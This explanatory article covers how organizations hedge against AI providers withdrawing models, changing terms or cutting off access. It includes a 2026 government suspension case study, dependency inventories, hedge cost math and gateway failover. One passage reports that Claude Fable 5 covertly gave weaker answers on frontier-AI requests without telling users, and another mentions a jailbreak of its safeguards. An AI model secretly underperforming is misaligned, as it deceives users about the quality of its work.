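# How businesses and governments hedge against AI providers changing terms or withdrawing models

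## How businesses lose access to an AI model

Many companies and public agencies rely on AI models that they neither own nor run. The provider, which develops the model or sells access to it, keeps it on its own servers or a cloud company's, and customers use it over the internet. Customers can lose access to a model they still depend on if the provider retires it, changes the terms of use or closes their account, or if a government orders the provider to cut them off. Businesses hedge by keeping a second model ready, negotiating contract terms, or running models on hardware they control. Some governments also fund their own models and computing.

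The control over access that leaves customers exposed also lets the provider, or a government acting through it, stop a model's use everywhere at once. Some arguments about AI safety rely on that power, so customers' hedges against losing access matter for safety as well as business continuity.

### What the customer rents

An insurer's software might summarize claims by sending the text of each one to an AI provider through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which programs exchange requests and answers. Each request includes a model identifier, which tells the provider's servers which model to run. The identifier for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is `claude-fable-5`. The servers run the model on the text and send back only a summary, so the insurer never receives any part of the model.

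A firm that dislikes the new release of a spreadsheet program can often keep running the old one for years without support, but it can't do this with a hosted model because it has no copy. The weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model, stay with the provider, so customers lose access when the provider stops serving the model. On Anthropic's API, a request to a retired model fails with a 404 error, the code a browser shows for a missing web page, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its past models and hopes to offer them publicly again at some point, but that is little help to customers whose software stops working when a model is retired.

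Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and no provider can take back a downloaded copy. But many customers use open-weight models through another company's servers, and that company can withdraw them like any other model. Snowflake, a data company that resells access to models, scheduled two of OpenAI's open-weight models for removal on May 1, 2026 (*Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*). Requests naming those models would fail from then on, though customers could still get the same weights elsewhere.

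### Who decides, and how much warning they give

A withdrawal here means any event after which a customer can no longer use a model it relied on. Retirement is the mildest kind, because the provider schedules it and announces it in advance. This announcement is called deprecation, and the model keeps working until its end date. Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so 61 days later, on November 30. OpenAI gave users of one image model six months' notice, from June 2 to December 1, 2026. Published notice periods vary by provider and by contract.

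Customers who buy through an intermediary may lose access to a model before its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 on June 15, 2026, but Snowflake's date for the same model was May 1. Retirements can also affect businesses that don't write software. Make is a service that lets customers assemble automated workflows from ready-made modules. Its notice *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned that existing modules using Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would fail when they next ran, so someone had to open each one and choose another model.

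A provider can keep a model running but change its policies or prices to terms that some customers cannot accept. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it also began requiring that prompts and answers be kept for 30 days, both on its own platform and on those of cloud companies. Consumer plans already had this rule, but it was new for organizations with zero-retention agreements, under which nothing had been stored. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the rule helps detect attacks that become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. The research firm Forrester pointed out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that the rule overrode agreements companies had already negotiated and that they could not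 opt out.

Nobody yet relied on Fable 5 that morning, so no running system broke, and a bank could stay on an older Claude model under the old terms. That option is temporary, because older models retire and the retention rule extends to future models of similar capability. Anthropic later conceded that many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, had found retention difficult. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic offered to let customers hold the data in their own cloud accounts, and it restored zero retention for eligible customers until that system was ready. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by November 23, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic's default for these models is still 30 days of retention.

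Customers can also lose access because of price. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans at launch but announced that it would remove the model from them on June 23, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits to use it.

The Fable 5 launch also brought a restriction that users could not see. The first evidence was in Anthropic's own 319-page system card, the document in which it describes a model's safety testing. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model was designed to give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic said this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and by the next day the company had apologized and promised to make the restriction visible. Software that watches for error messages will miss this kind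 of restriction, so anyone hedging against it could detect it only by checking the quality of the answers.

A provider can also cut off a single customer. On April 17, 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm (OECD, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, 2026). Belo's technology chief said that an email cited a violation of the terms of use without specifying which term, and that the only way to appeal was through a Google Form. NDTV reported that staff lost access to their integrations and conversation histories as well as the model. Belo regained access after about 15 hours. According to Tom's Hardware, the only apparent explanation was a false positive. Having a second Claude model on standby would not have helped, because the suspension covered the whole organization.

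Sometimes a provider cuts off a customer at a government's request. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) cite a source close to Anthropic who said that US officials asked Anthropic in the spring to end a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, its model line with the strongest hacking abilities. The source said Anthropic quickly did so.

Belo's case was a suspension, a withdrawal with little or no notice. A suspension caused by a law or government order is a legal interruption. The largest so far came in June 2026.

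### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released on June 9, are the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, used smaller AI systems called classifiers to spot risky requests and pass them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved partners, mostly for defending important software.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable. Amazon told Anthropic. Then on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

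Accounts differ on how Friday began. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said it got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. It is undisputed that at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive suspending access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, which runs export controls. Anthropic could face criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

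CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the order restricted access by foreigners and did not require a general shutdown. It relied on the idea of a "deemed export", which treats giving a foreigner in Chicago access to a controlled technology as sending it abroad. To comply and still serve Americans, Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality. It had no reliable way to check that in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone, and even companies with entirely American staff lost access to Fable.

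The developer Willison (2026) recorded when access ended, using a script that sent "hi" to `claude-fable-5` about once a minute. At 9:58 p.m. Eastern the script received a greeting, and at 9:59 it received a 404 error with a suggestion to use Opus 4.8. Customers who were following the news that Friday night therefore had a little over four and a half hours between the arrival of the directive and the loss of access. All of Anthropic's other models remained available.

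The government justified the export controls by citing the security danger and Anthropic's conduct. Officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the workaround gave access to the full cyberattack abilities of the more advanced model. An official told Axios that rival models posed no such threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking spoke of a "lack of seriousness." Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks also denied any link to earlier clashes, including that February's order telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

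Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It added that treating a narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would halt new releases across the industry, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

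The published evidence on the technical question favors Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one working attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and was also the one that showed Moussouris the report.

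No test can settle the complaint about conduct. Distrust seems to have been building before the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations for Mythos access and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. A customer who monitored only the model's performance would have had no warning of this.

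Talks stalled on June 16. On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on Fable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that access was back worldwide on July 1. The interruption lasted more than 18 days, and longer for customers who bought Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where Anthropic promised only to restore it as quickly as possible.

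Fable behaved slightly differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

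### Which hedge fits which withdrawal

In June the simplest hedge was to switch to an older model from the same provider, though even that took some work. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their systems for aliases and fallback rules that still pointed to the suspended models, and to check whether promises to customers or sector rules required a review before switching. For Belo in April, only a model from another provider or a model of its own would have worked.

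One hedge against losing access to a model is a substitute model, which the customer has tested in advance for the same task. Another is a routing layer, also called a gateway, which is software that sends each of an application's requests to one of several models. If that model fails, the routing layer can automatically switch to another, which is called failover. Self-hosting means running an open-weight model on hardware the user owns or rents. A sovereign AI program is a government's effort to secure models or computing that no foreign state or company can cut off.

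| Withdrawal | Who decides | Notice in the example | Hedge aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retirement | Provider or reseller | 61 days (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Substitute model, tested before the end date |
| Change of policy or price | Provider | None (30-day retention) | Contract terms; self-hosting for data that must stay in-house |
| Cutoff of one customer | Provider, sometimes at a government's request | None (Belo) | Failover to a second provider; contract terms on suspension |
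| Government order | Government | Under five hours (Fable 5) | Failover to a model outside the order; self-hosting; for states, a sovereign AI program |

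## Measuring how much depends on one provider

To choose among these hedges, an organization has to know which of its systems would stop if a provider withdrew a model, and what that would cost. Many organizations don't know this. In a January 2026 survey by the security firm Panorays, only 15% of 200 US security chiefs said they had full visibility into their software supply chains, according to VentureBeat.

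### Taking the inventory

Measuring dependence starts with a list of every use of a model, and the provider's records are the quickest source. Anthropic lets customers download a spreadsheet of their usage by model and API key (the password that identifies a program to the provider). If five applications share a key, the spreadsheet can't show which one made each call, so it helps to give each application its own. The list should also record where the organization buys each model, since resellers' retirement dates can differ from the developer's. Anthropic advises cloud customers to look up retirement dates instead of waiting for an email.

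These records leave out models inside purchased software. A customer service product might send every ticket to Claude even though the company using it has no contract with Anthropic. The US government had this problem after February's order to stop using Anthropic's models. Some uses were easy to find, such as the Claude pilot listed in the Office of Personnel Management's published AI inventory (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026). Others were inside contractors' products. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, relied on prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, according to a Reuters story in Air Force Times (2026). One source said Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of the software. The Defense Department ordered its contractors to assess and report their reliance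 on Anthropic.

Merritt Baer, chief security officer at Enkrypt AI, told VentureBeat that organizations should log the calls their systems make and ask each supplier which models it uses, where those models run and what it would fall back on. She also recommends a "kill test", in which an organization disables the key for its most important provider in a staging environment (a copy of the system that customers don't use), watches for 48 hours and writes down what breaks. The test can reveal unlisted dependencies, including ones where a feature gets worse without producing an error. But disabling the customer's key doesn't cut off models that a supplier reaches with its own key, so for those the customer has to rely on the supplier's answers.

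The next step is to find where each model identifier is written. A developer can hard-code an identifier such as `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` by typing it directly into the program, or put it in a settings file that the program reads. With a settings file, someone can change the model by editing one line. Hard-coded identifiers may be scattered over many files, and requests that use a missed one will fail on the model's retirement date.

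The date at the end of the identifier pins the application to one version of the model. If the application uses a more general name, the provider can redirect that name to a newer version, which can change the application's behavior without any change to its code. Pinning doesn't protect against retirement, though. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, under both its dated and undated names.

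In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) scanned 692 open-source projects and found model calls without a pinned version in 55% of them. Their scanner reads one file at a time. They examined 86 of its errors, across all the coding faults it looks for, and 60 involved values that reached the call through variables, wrappers or other files. A code search will therefore miss some model identifiers, and the call logs are a useful check.

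Each identifier also needs an end date, if the provider has announced one. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a machine-readable field called `shutdown_date`, so a script can check the whole inventory every night. If there is no date, the inventory can record the minimum notice the provider promises before a shutdown. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models but says that preview models may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models.

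Changing the identifier is often not enough, so the inventory should also list anything else tied to the model. Prompts, the written instructions an application sends with each request, may need rewording for another model. Request settings may also stop working. For example, the latest version of Anthropic's API rejects `temperature`, a common setting that controls how varied the answers are.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a customer's own examples, makes the customer more dependent on the provider because the customer can't take the resulting model elsewhere. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will stop working on January 14, 2027, eight days after OpenAI closes self-serve fine-tuning to its last existing customers. A company that has kept its training examples can still use them with another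 provider.

Providers may also hold data that customers need. OpenAI set November 30, 2026, as the end date for prompts stored on its servers and for its tools for testing models' answers. Belo's staff lost their conversation histories during the April suspension. Organizations can avoid this kind of loss by keeping their own copies of prompts, training examples and test questions.

The last step is to rank the uses by how long an outage each can bear. Continuity planners call this limit the maximum tolerable downtime, which *MTD*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines as the time a process can be disrupted "without causing significant harm to the organization's mission." *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (Mesaglio, D'Hoinne and colleagues, 2026), a note from the research firm Gartner, also suggests considering how autonomously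 the model acts, whether its actions can be reversed and how much the work depends on that particular model. It adds that people would have to take over some work because no lesser model could do it. Pentagon staff went back to querying some large datasets by hand in Excel.

For the insurer that summarizes claims, part of an inventory might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Use | Where the identifier is | What else is tied to the model | Longest bearable outage |
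|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | Settings file | Prompts, conversation histories | 1 hour |
| Fraud scoring | Hard-coded in one file | Fine-tuned model | 1 day |
| Claims summaries | Hard-coded in three files | Prompts | 3 days, while staff read the claims themselves |
| Letter translation | Inside a supplier's product | Unknown until the supplier answers | 2 weeks |

The insurer can then compare the last column with the time it would need to put a replacement into service, which can be much longer than the time needed to change the code. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase out Anthropic's products, but Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

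### What developers did when models retired

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) provides the best evidence on how ready applications are for a model's retirement. Kim searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for commits (saved changes) that moved an application off a retired model, and found 22,555 of them from 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026. Kim could match 5,139 of these commits to retirements announced by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down.

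Two researchers independently read a sample of 300 matched commits. Only 62% were real migrations away from a retired model. Most of the others updated lists of models or mentioned the model for some other reason. These false matches were more common before shutdown dates than after, so adjusting for them raised Kim's estimate of the share of late migrations from 72% to 82%. The median migration came 39 days after shutdown. Popular projects migrated no more promptly than obscure ones.

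A late commit does not always mean a broken product. In the hand-coded sample, 40% of the genuine late migrations repaired a running product, 45% were planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14% cleaned up model lists. Some of the applications may no longer have been in use, and some developers may have changed models earlier and tidied the code later. Kim writes in the abstract that the late migrations came after the application had started failing, which is more than this coding supports. If the sample is typical, about a third of all migrations (40% of 82%) repaired something that had already broken, which is still a lot for events that providers announce in advance.

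Some failures were hard to notice because programmers often write code that catches an error and shows the user something more presentable. When the model became unavailable, this code returned an apology, an empty result or a canned demonstration. One dog-breed identifier answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The coders found silent failures like these in 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%), and one developer wrote that an analysis feature had been failing unnoticed in production.

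Longer notice seems to help. Kim estimates that 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, were late, against 66% for OpenAI. The figure was only 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants. According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, users had a full year's notice before the API closed on August 26, 2026. In Kim's statistical model, the odds of a late migration fell by a little over 60% with each doubling of the notice period.

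That estimate depends heavily on the Assistants API, and leaving it required rewriting code, which may have pushed developers to plan ahead. Across the other OpenAI and Anthropic retirements that Kim lists, notice ranged from 60 to 234 days and the share of migrations that were late ranged from 59% to 98%, with little clear pattern between the two. For example, OpenAI gave 183 days' notice for a preview of GPT-4 with vision, and 97% of those migrations were late. When Kim compared 13 retirements instead of thousands of commits, the link between notice and lateness fell just short of statistical significance. A year's notice probably helps, but the evidence that four months is better than two is weak.

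Most fixes were small. The median migration added six lines of code to applications that only send prompts, 63 to agents, which use tools and take several steps, and 155 to applications that search a document store before answering. The median for fine-tuned applications was 693, but there were only 62 of them. Line counts exclude the work of checking that the new model works. Few developers seem to have done much of that, as 4.5% of commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a test suite.

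Kim concluded that 94% of migrating applications had hard-coded the model identifier, because only 6% of migrations changed only configuration or documentation files. This probably overstates the problem, because a developer who keeps the identifier in a hosting company's control panel can change it there without making a commit, and would never appear in the data.

Routing layers made little difference to whether developers migrated before shutdown. Only 3% of migrations were in code that already sent its calls through such a layer, and another 4% added a layer while changing models. Where a layer already existed, 70% of migrations came after shutdown, compared with 72% where there was no layer. Someone still has to tell the layer which model to use next. Kim also writes that an existing layer shrinks the fix, but the study's median fix added 20 lines where a layer existed and 8 where none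 did. Projects with routing layers may be larger.

Few developers left their provider when it retired a model. Of the migrations that named a new model, 8% moved to a different provider and 16% added a second provider alongside the first. In the 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time and 73% were late afterwards, though fixes came sooner after the first retirement. The sample is too small to rule out a modest drop in the share of late migrations.

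Many open-source projects are hobbies or demonstrations, and a bank with a vendor-management team may do far better. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* provides partial evidence on businesses, using monitoring data from more than a thousand of the company's customers. It found that they adopted new models quickly but were slow to drop old ones. In March 2026, GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests Datadog examined, even though OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT. OpenAI has since scheduled two versions of GPT-4o for removal from its API on January 14, 2027. The data show that businesses keep using aging models, but not whether they miss the deadlines.

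### When a hedge pays for itself

The inventory shows what would stop if the provider withdrew a model. Whether a hedge is worth paying for depends on how likely the loss is, how large it would be and how much of it the hedge would prevent.

Suppose a service earns $200,000 a day and depends on one model, which the provider withdraws for 19 days, about as long as the June suspension. Without a hedge, the company loses 60% of its revenue over that period, or $2.28 million. With a hedge, it loses 60% for one day while it switches to a substitute, then 10% for 18 days because the substitute is slightly worse, for a total of $480,000. The hedge therefore saves $1.8 million. If it costs $150,000 a year, it pays for itself only when the chance of such an event is above 150,000 / 1,800,000, or 8.3% a year, which is about one event every 12 years.

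In general:

break-even chance = C / (R × (L − r) × (D − s))

C is the yearly cost of the hedge and R is daily revenue. L is the share of revenue lost without the model, and r is the share still lost with the substitute. D is the number of days the company would be without a working replacement if it had not hedged, and s is the number of days it takes to switch. The table changes one assumption at a time.

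| Assumption changed | Saved per event | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8 million | 8.3% |
| Hedge costs $500,000 a year | $1.8 million | 27.8% |
| Service earns $20,000 a day | $180,000 | 83.3% |
| Losing the model costs 30% of revenue, not 60% | $720,000 | 20.8% |
| Substitute loses 30% of revenue, not 10% | $1.08 million | 13.9% |
| Switching takes 5 days, not 1 | $1.4 million | 10.7% |
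| Withdrawal lasts 5 days | $400,000 | 37.5% |
| Withdrawal lasts 60 days | $5.9 million | 2.5% |
| Unhedged company finds an equally good substitute in 5 days | $400,000 | 37.5% |

Companies are most likely to overlook the last row. Most unhedged companies would start looking for a replacement the same morning, rather than do nothing for 19 days as the original example assumes. In June, Anthropic's older models were still available. Since the typical prompt-only application in Kim's data needed six new lines, many companies could have something running within days. By paying for a hedge in advance, they would get a shorter gap and a substitute they had already tested. A fine-tuned application or one that needs a regulator's approval is closer to the original example.

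The example also counts lost revenue as lost profit. If half of each dollar of revenue covers costs that stop when sales stop, the saving halves and the break-even chance doubles to 16.7%. The loss shrinks further if customers wait and buy later, and grows if customers leave for good.

The yearly chance of a withdrawal is the least reliable number. Mesaglio and colleagues describe June's order as the first time a government had blocked access to a live model, and one event is not enough to estimate a rate. It is easier to judge whether 8.3% seems too high or too low than to estimate the chance from nothing. The figure should cover withdrawals that long from any cause, but not shorter ones. In Belo's 15-hour suspension, for example, a hedge that took a day to activate would have saved nothing.

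Model retirements need a different calculation because they are nearly certain. The company will have to migrate anyway, so preparing early mostly changes when it does the work. Checking shutdown dates automatically and keeping model identifiers in a settings file take so little work that they are worth doing for almost any application in regular use.

Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* calls reliance on a single model a "fatal liability" and tells technology chiefs to fund minimum backup options now, though it acknowledges that the change is expensive. That advice suits a company whose main product stops working without the model, but it goes too far as a general rule. The service earning $20,000 a day would need an event in five years out of six to justify the same $150,000 hedge. Not hedging is also reasonable when staff can do the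 work by hand for a few weeks, or when no available substitute would recover much of the loss.

Two things can justify paying for a hedge that fails this test. One is a loss the company could not survive, since a low average loss over many years doesn't help a firm that goes bankrupt in the first. Businesses usually insure against such losses, but insurance may not be available here. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used insurers' public materials to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They concluded that dependence on a shared foundation model falls outside conventional private insurance, because one upstream failure could produce claims from many policyholders at once.

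The other is that several uses may depend on the same provider. Ten internal tools that each earn or save $20,000 a day might all fail the test when assessed separately. If one suspension would stop all ten and one $150,000 hedge would cover them, the figure is again 8.3%, as in the original example. The company should add up the losses by provider before deciding, including those from models inside its suppliers' products.

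## Routing requests across several providers

A routing layer can move an application to another model in seconds, but only to a model that someone has already added to its list. That is probably why Kim found that projects with a routing layer replaced retired models about as late as projects without one.

### How a request travels

Suppose the insurer had sent its claims summaries through a gateway on the night of June 12, with Fable 5 as its first choice and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as its second. The claims software sends the text to the gateway under an alias such as `claims-summary` instead of a model name, and the gateway's settings list the models behind that alias. An engineer can change the model for every application that uses the alias by editing this list.

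Providers' APIs differ, so the gateway accepts requests in one common format and translates them for each provider. For example, OpenAI's chat format can put the standing instructions to the model in the same list as the user's messages, while Anthropic's keeps them in a separate field. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, supports more than 100 providers, according to *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), a study of what happens to conversations during failover.

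The gateway also tracks whether each model is working, either by sending short test requests (health checks) or by counting recent errors. If Fable 5 appears to be working, the gateway sends it the insurer's request and starts a timer. If no answer arrives within the time limit, say 20 seconds, the attempt times out.

Many failures last only a moment, so the gateway tries the same model again before moving on. Pandey and Singh's test software retries after error 429, which means the customer has sent too many requests, and after 502, 503 and 504, which usually mean trouble on the provider's side. The wait before each retry is

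wait = min(30 seconds, 2^a + U)

where a is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. The first wait is therefore one to two seconds, the second two to three, the third four to five, and none exceeds 30. The growing waits give an overloaded provider time to recover, and the random part keeps many requests from coming back at the same instant. Engineers call this exponential backoff with jitter.

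With a 20-second timeout and two retries, a request would spend 63 to 65 seconds on an unresponsive model before the gateway tried the next one. A circuit breaker spares later requests that delay. After a set number of failures, it sends all requests straight to the next model on the list for a while, then lets one through to the original model to check whether it has recovered.

At 9:59 p.m. on June 12, requests for Fable 5 began to return a 404 error, and retrying them would not have helped. A well-configured gateway would have treated the error as permanent and sent the summary to GPT-5.5 at once. A gateway set up only for outages might have returned the error to the claims software, because a 404 often means that the request contains a mistake.

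The list of providers that a router can use should include only those allowed to receive the data. Otherwise, if a hospital has negotiated zero retention with one provider, an automatic switch could send patient records to another that stores them for 30 days.

### Routing to save money

Many companies use routing layers mainly to cut costs, by sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) reviews some of this research. FrugalGPT, which tries a series of models in turn, cut costs by up to 98% while matching the best model's quality. RouteLLM uses data on which answers people prefer to learn which requests need the stronger model. It cut costs by 85% on one benchmark and 45% on another.

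A router built to cut costs may be useless as a hedge. If the cheap and expensive models both come from Anthropic, the customer loses both if Anthropic suspends its account. Even with two providers, the cheap model may be unable to handle the hard requests that normally go to the expensive one. A failover list may need a model that costs more but comes from a different company and has enough capacity for all the traffic.

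Cost routing does have one benefit for continuity. If the second provider handles real requests every day, the company will notice an expired key or an unpaid bill before it needs that provider in an emergency.

### What a switch can lose

With most chat APIs, the application sends the whole conversation again with every new message, so a second provider can receive everything the first one had. Switching is harder when the provider stores the conversation. OpenAI's Assistants API, for example, kept conversations in "threads" on OpenAI's servers, and an application could send just the latest message and the thread's identifier. Another provider can't use that identifier or the identifier of an uploaded file.

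Switching providers is riskier for agents than for simpler applications. Each provider has its own format for describing tools, such as a function that looks up a policy number, and for a model's requests to use them. A gateway can translate the common parts, but a tool that runs on the provider's own servers, such as a built-in web search, may have no exact equivalent elsewhere. If the switch happens mid-task, the second model also needs a record of what the first one did, or it might pay the same claim twice.

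Switching providers also means losing cached prompts. Providers can keep a processed copy of a long prompt that many requests share, and they charge less when a request reuses it. The new provider has to process the prompt from the beginning, so the first requests cost more and may take longer.

Sara Landi Tortoli, an AI product strategist, gave the usual advice in LeadDev's *AI models can disappear overnight* (2026), which is to keep tools, memory, prompts, routing and evaluations outside the model and plug the model in last. This makes switching easier, but the company then has to build and maintain what the provider would otherwise supply.

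### ContinuityBench

Pandey and Singh measured how often a conversation survives a switch between providers. They generated 150 artificial conversations. Each began with a fact, such as a preference for Thai food, moved on to unrelated subjects and ended with a question about the fact. When the final question arrived, their software simulated a failure of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and sent it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. They ran the set five times, with 100 conversations in progress at once, for 750 failovers in all.

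Claude recalled the fact in 744 of 750 cases (99.2%) when it received the full history, and in none when it received only the last question. In the six failures with the full history, it left out a detail, such as the day in a date.

The 0% result follows from the design of the comparison system, which discarded everything except the user's last message, so Claude could only have guessed. Pandey and Singh call this the industry standard, but their own account of existing gateways contradicts that. They write that LiteLLM forwards the identical request to the next provider and that Portkey, another gateway, retries with the same content. They also explain that in the common chat format, this content includes the full conversation.

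An application that resends its conversation history would therefore keep that history during an ordinary LiteLLM failover. The method that scored 99.2% likewise passes on the list of messages it received. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, which has a routing product that stores conversations, so they have an interest in making existing gateways look worse. Their warning does apply to applications that rely on the provider to store the history.

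The 99.2% figure is more useful because it shows that one company's model can continue a short conversation that another company's model began. The 750 failovers are weaker evidence than 750 different conversations would be, because the five runs repeated the same 150 conversations with the models' randomness setting at zero. No conversation had more than 11 messages, and the study did not test tools, images, answers interrupted halfway or a second failure. Sending the history added little delay at this length, as the median response took 4.5 seconds with it and 4.3 seconds without.

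Two breakdowns during development may matter more to anyone building a gateway. The first was a retry storm. Pandey and Singh had tried Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as a fallback, on a free plan that allowed 15 requests a minute. When 100 conversations failed over to it at once, Google accepted a few requests and rejected the rest. Each rejected request was retried after exactly two seconds, so the retries arrived together, at a rate of up to 3,000 a minute. The limit never reset, and eventually the gateway crashed.

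Pandey and Singh then switched to random, increasingly long waits between retries, which they call "necessary and sufficient" to solve the problem. They did not show that the waits were sufficient, because they also dropped Gemini from the final test. Spreading out retries doesn't create capacity. At 15 requests a minute, 100 requests take almost seven minutes, but the five retries in their settings allow at most 36 seconds of waiting in total. A company that relies on failover has to arrange in advance for the second provider to set a limit high enough for its full traffic. After a large withdrawal, other customers may be moving to the same provider.

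The second breakdown mixed up conversations. With five conversations running at once, nearly all kept their context, but with 100, only about 28% did. The test software kept the histories in a shared store, where parallel requests overwrote one another's data, so the fallback model received pieces of other conversations. This bug was in the test software, but a commercial gateway that stores histories could have a similar one and send one customer's text to another.

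### The same model from several sellers

Customers can increasingly buy the same model from several cloud companies. Anthropic's models were already available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026) reported that a deal announced on October 21 would put OpenAI's models on the same three clouds, with general availability at Google planned for the following weeks. *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’* (Haranas, 2026) reported that OpenAI also had offers on Oracle's marketplace by November 20.

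A gateway can list the same GPT model at Amazon and at Google as two separate entries. If one cloud has an outage, requests go to the other, and the prompts should need little or no rewriting. But this doesn't help if the developer withdraws the model. In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on all three clouds and on its own platform, and *Fable's return and fallout* reports that cloud customers got it back soon after July 1.

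Having an account with Amazon or Google as well might have helped Belo, because it would have been separate from the one with Anthropic. Anthropic could still have asked the cloud company to cut Belo off.

| Event | Same model on another cloud | Another model from the same developer | Model from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage at one cloud | Works | Works if it runs elsewhere | Works if it runs elsewhere |
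| Withdrawal of one model | Fails | Works | Works |
| Developer suspends the customer | May work | Fails on the same account | Works |
| Government order against one developer | Fails if it covers the model | Depends on the order | Works |
| Government order against all US developers | Fails for US models | Fails for US models | Works only with a non-US developer |

The last row is hypothetical, since June's order covered only two models from one company.

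Open-weight models offer more choice because many companies host the same weights, but performance varies by host. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models at competing hosts. On a small set of math problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 75% at the best of 11 hosts and 40% at the worst. Hosts can compress the weights to save memory, and their software and time limits differ.

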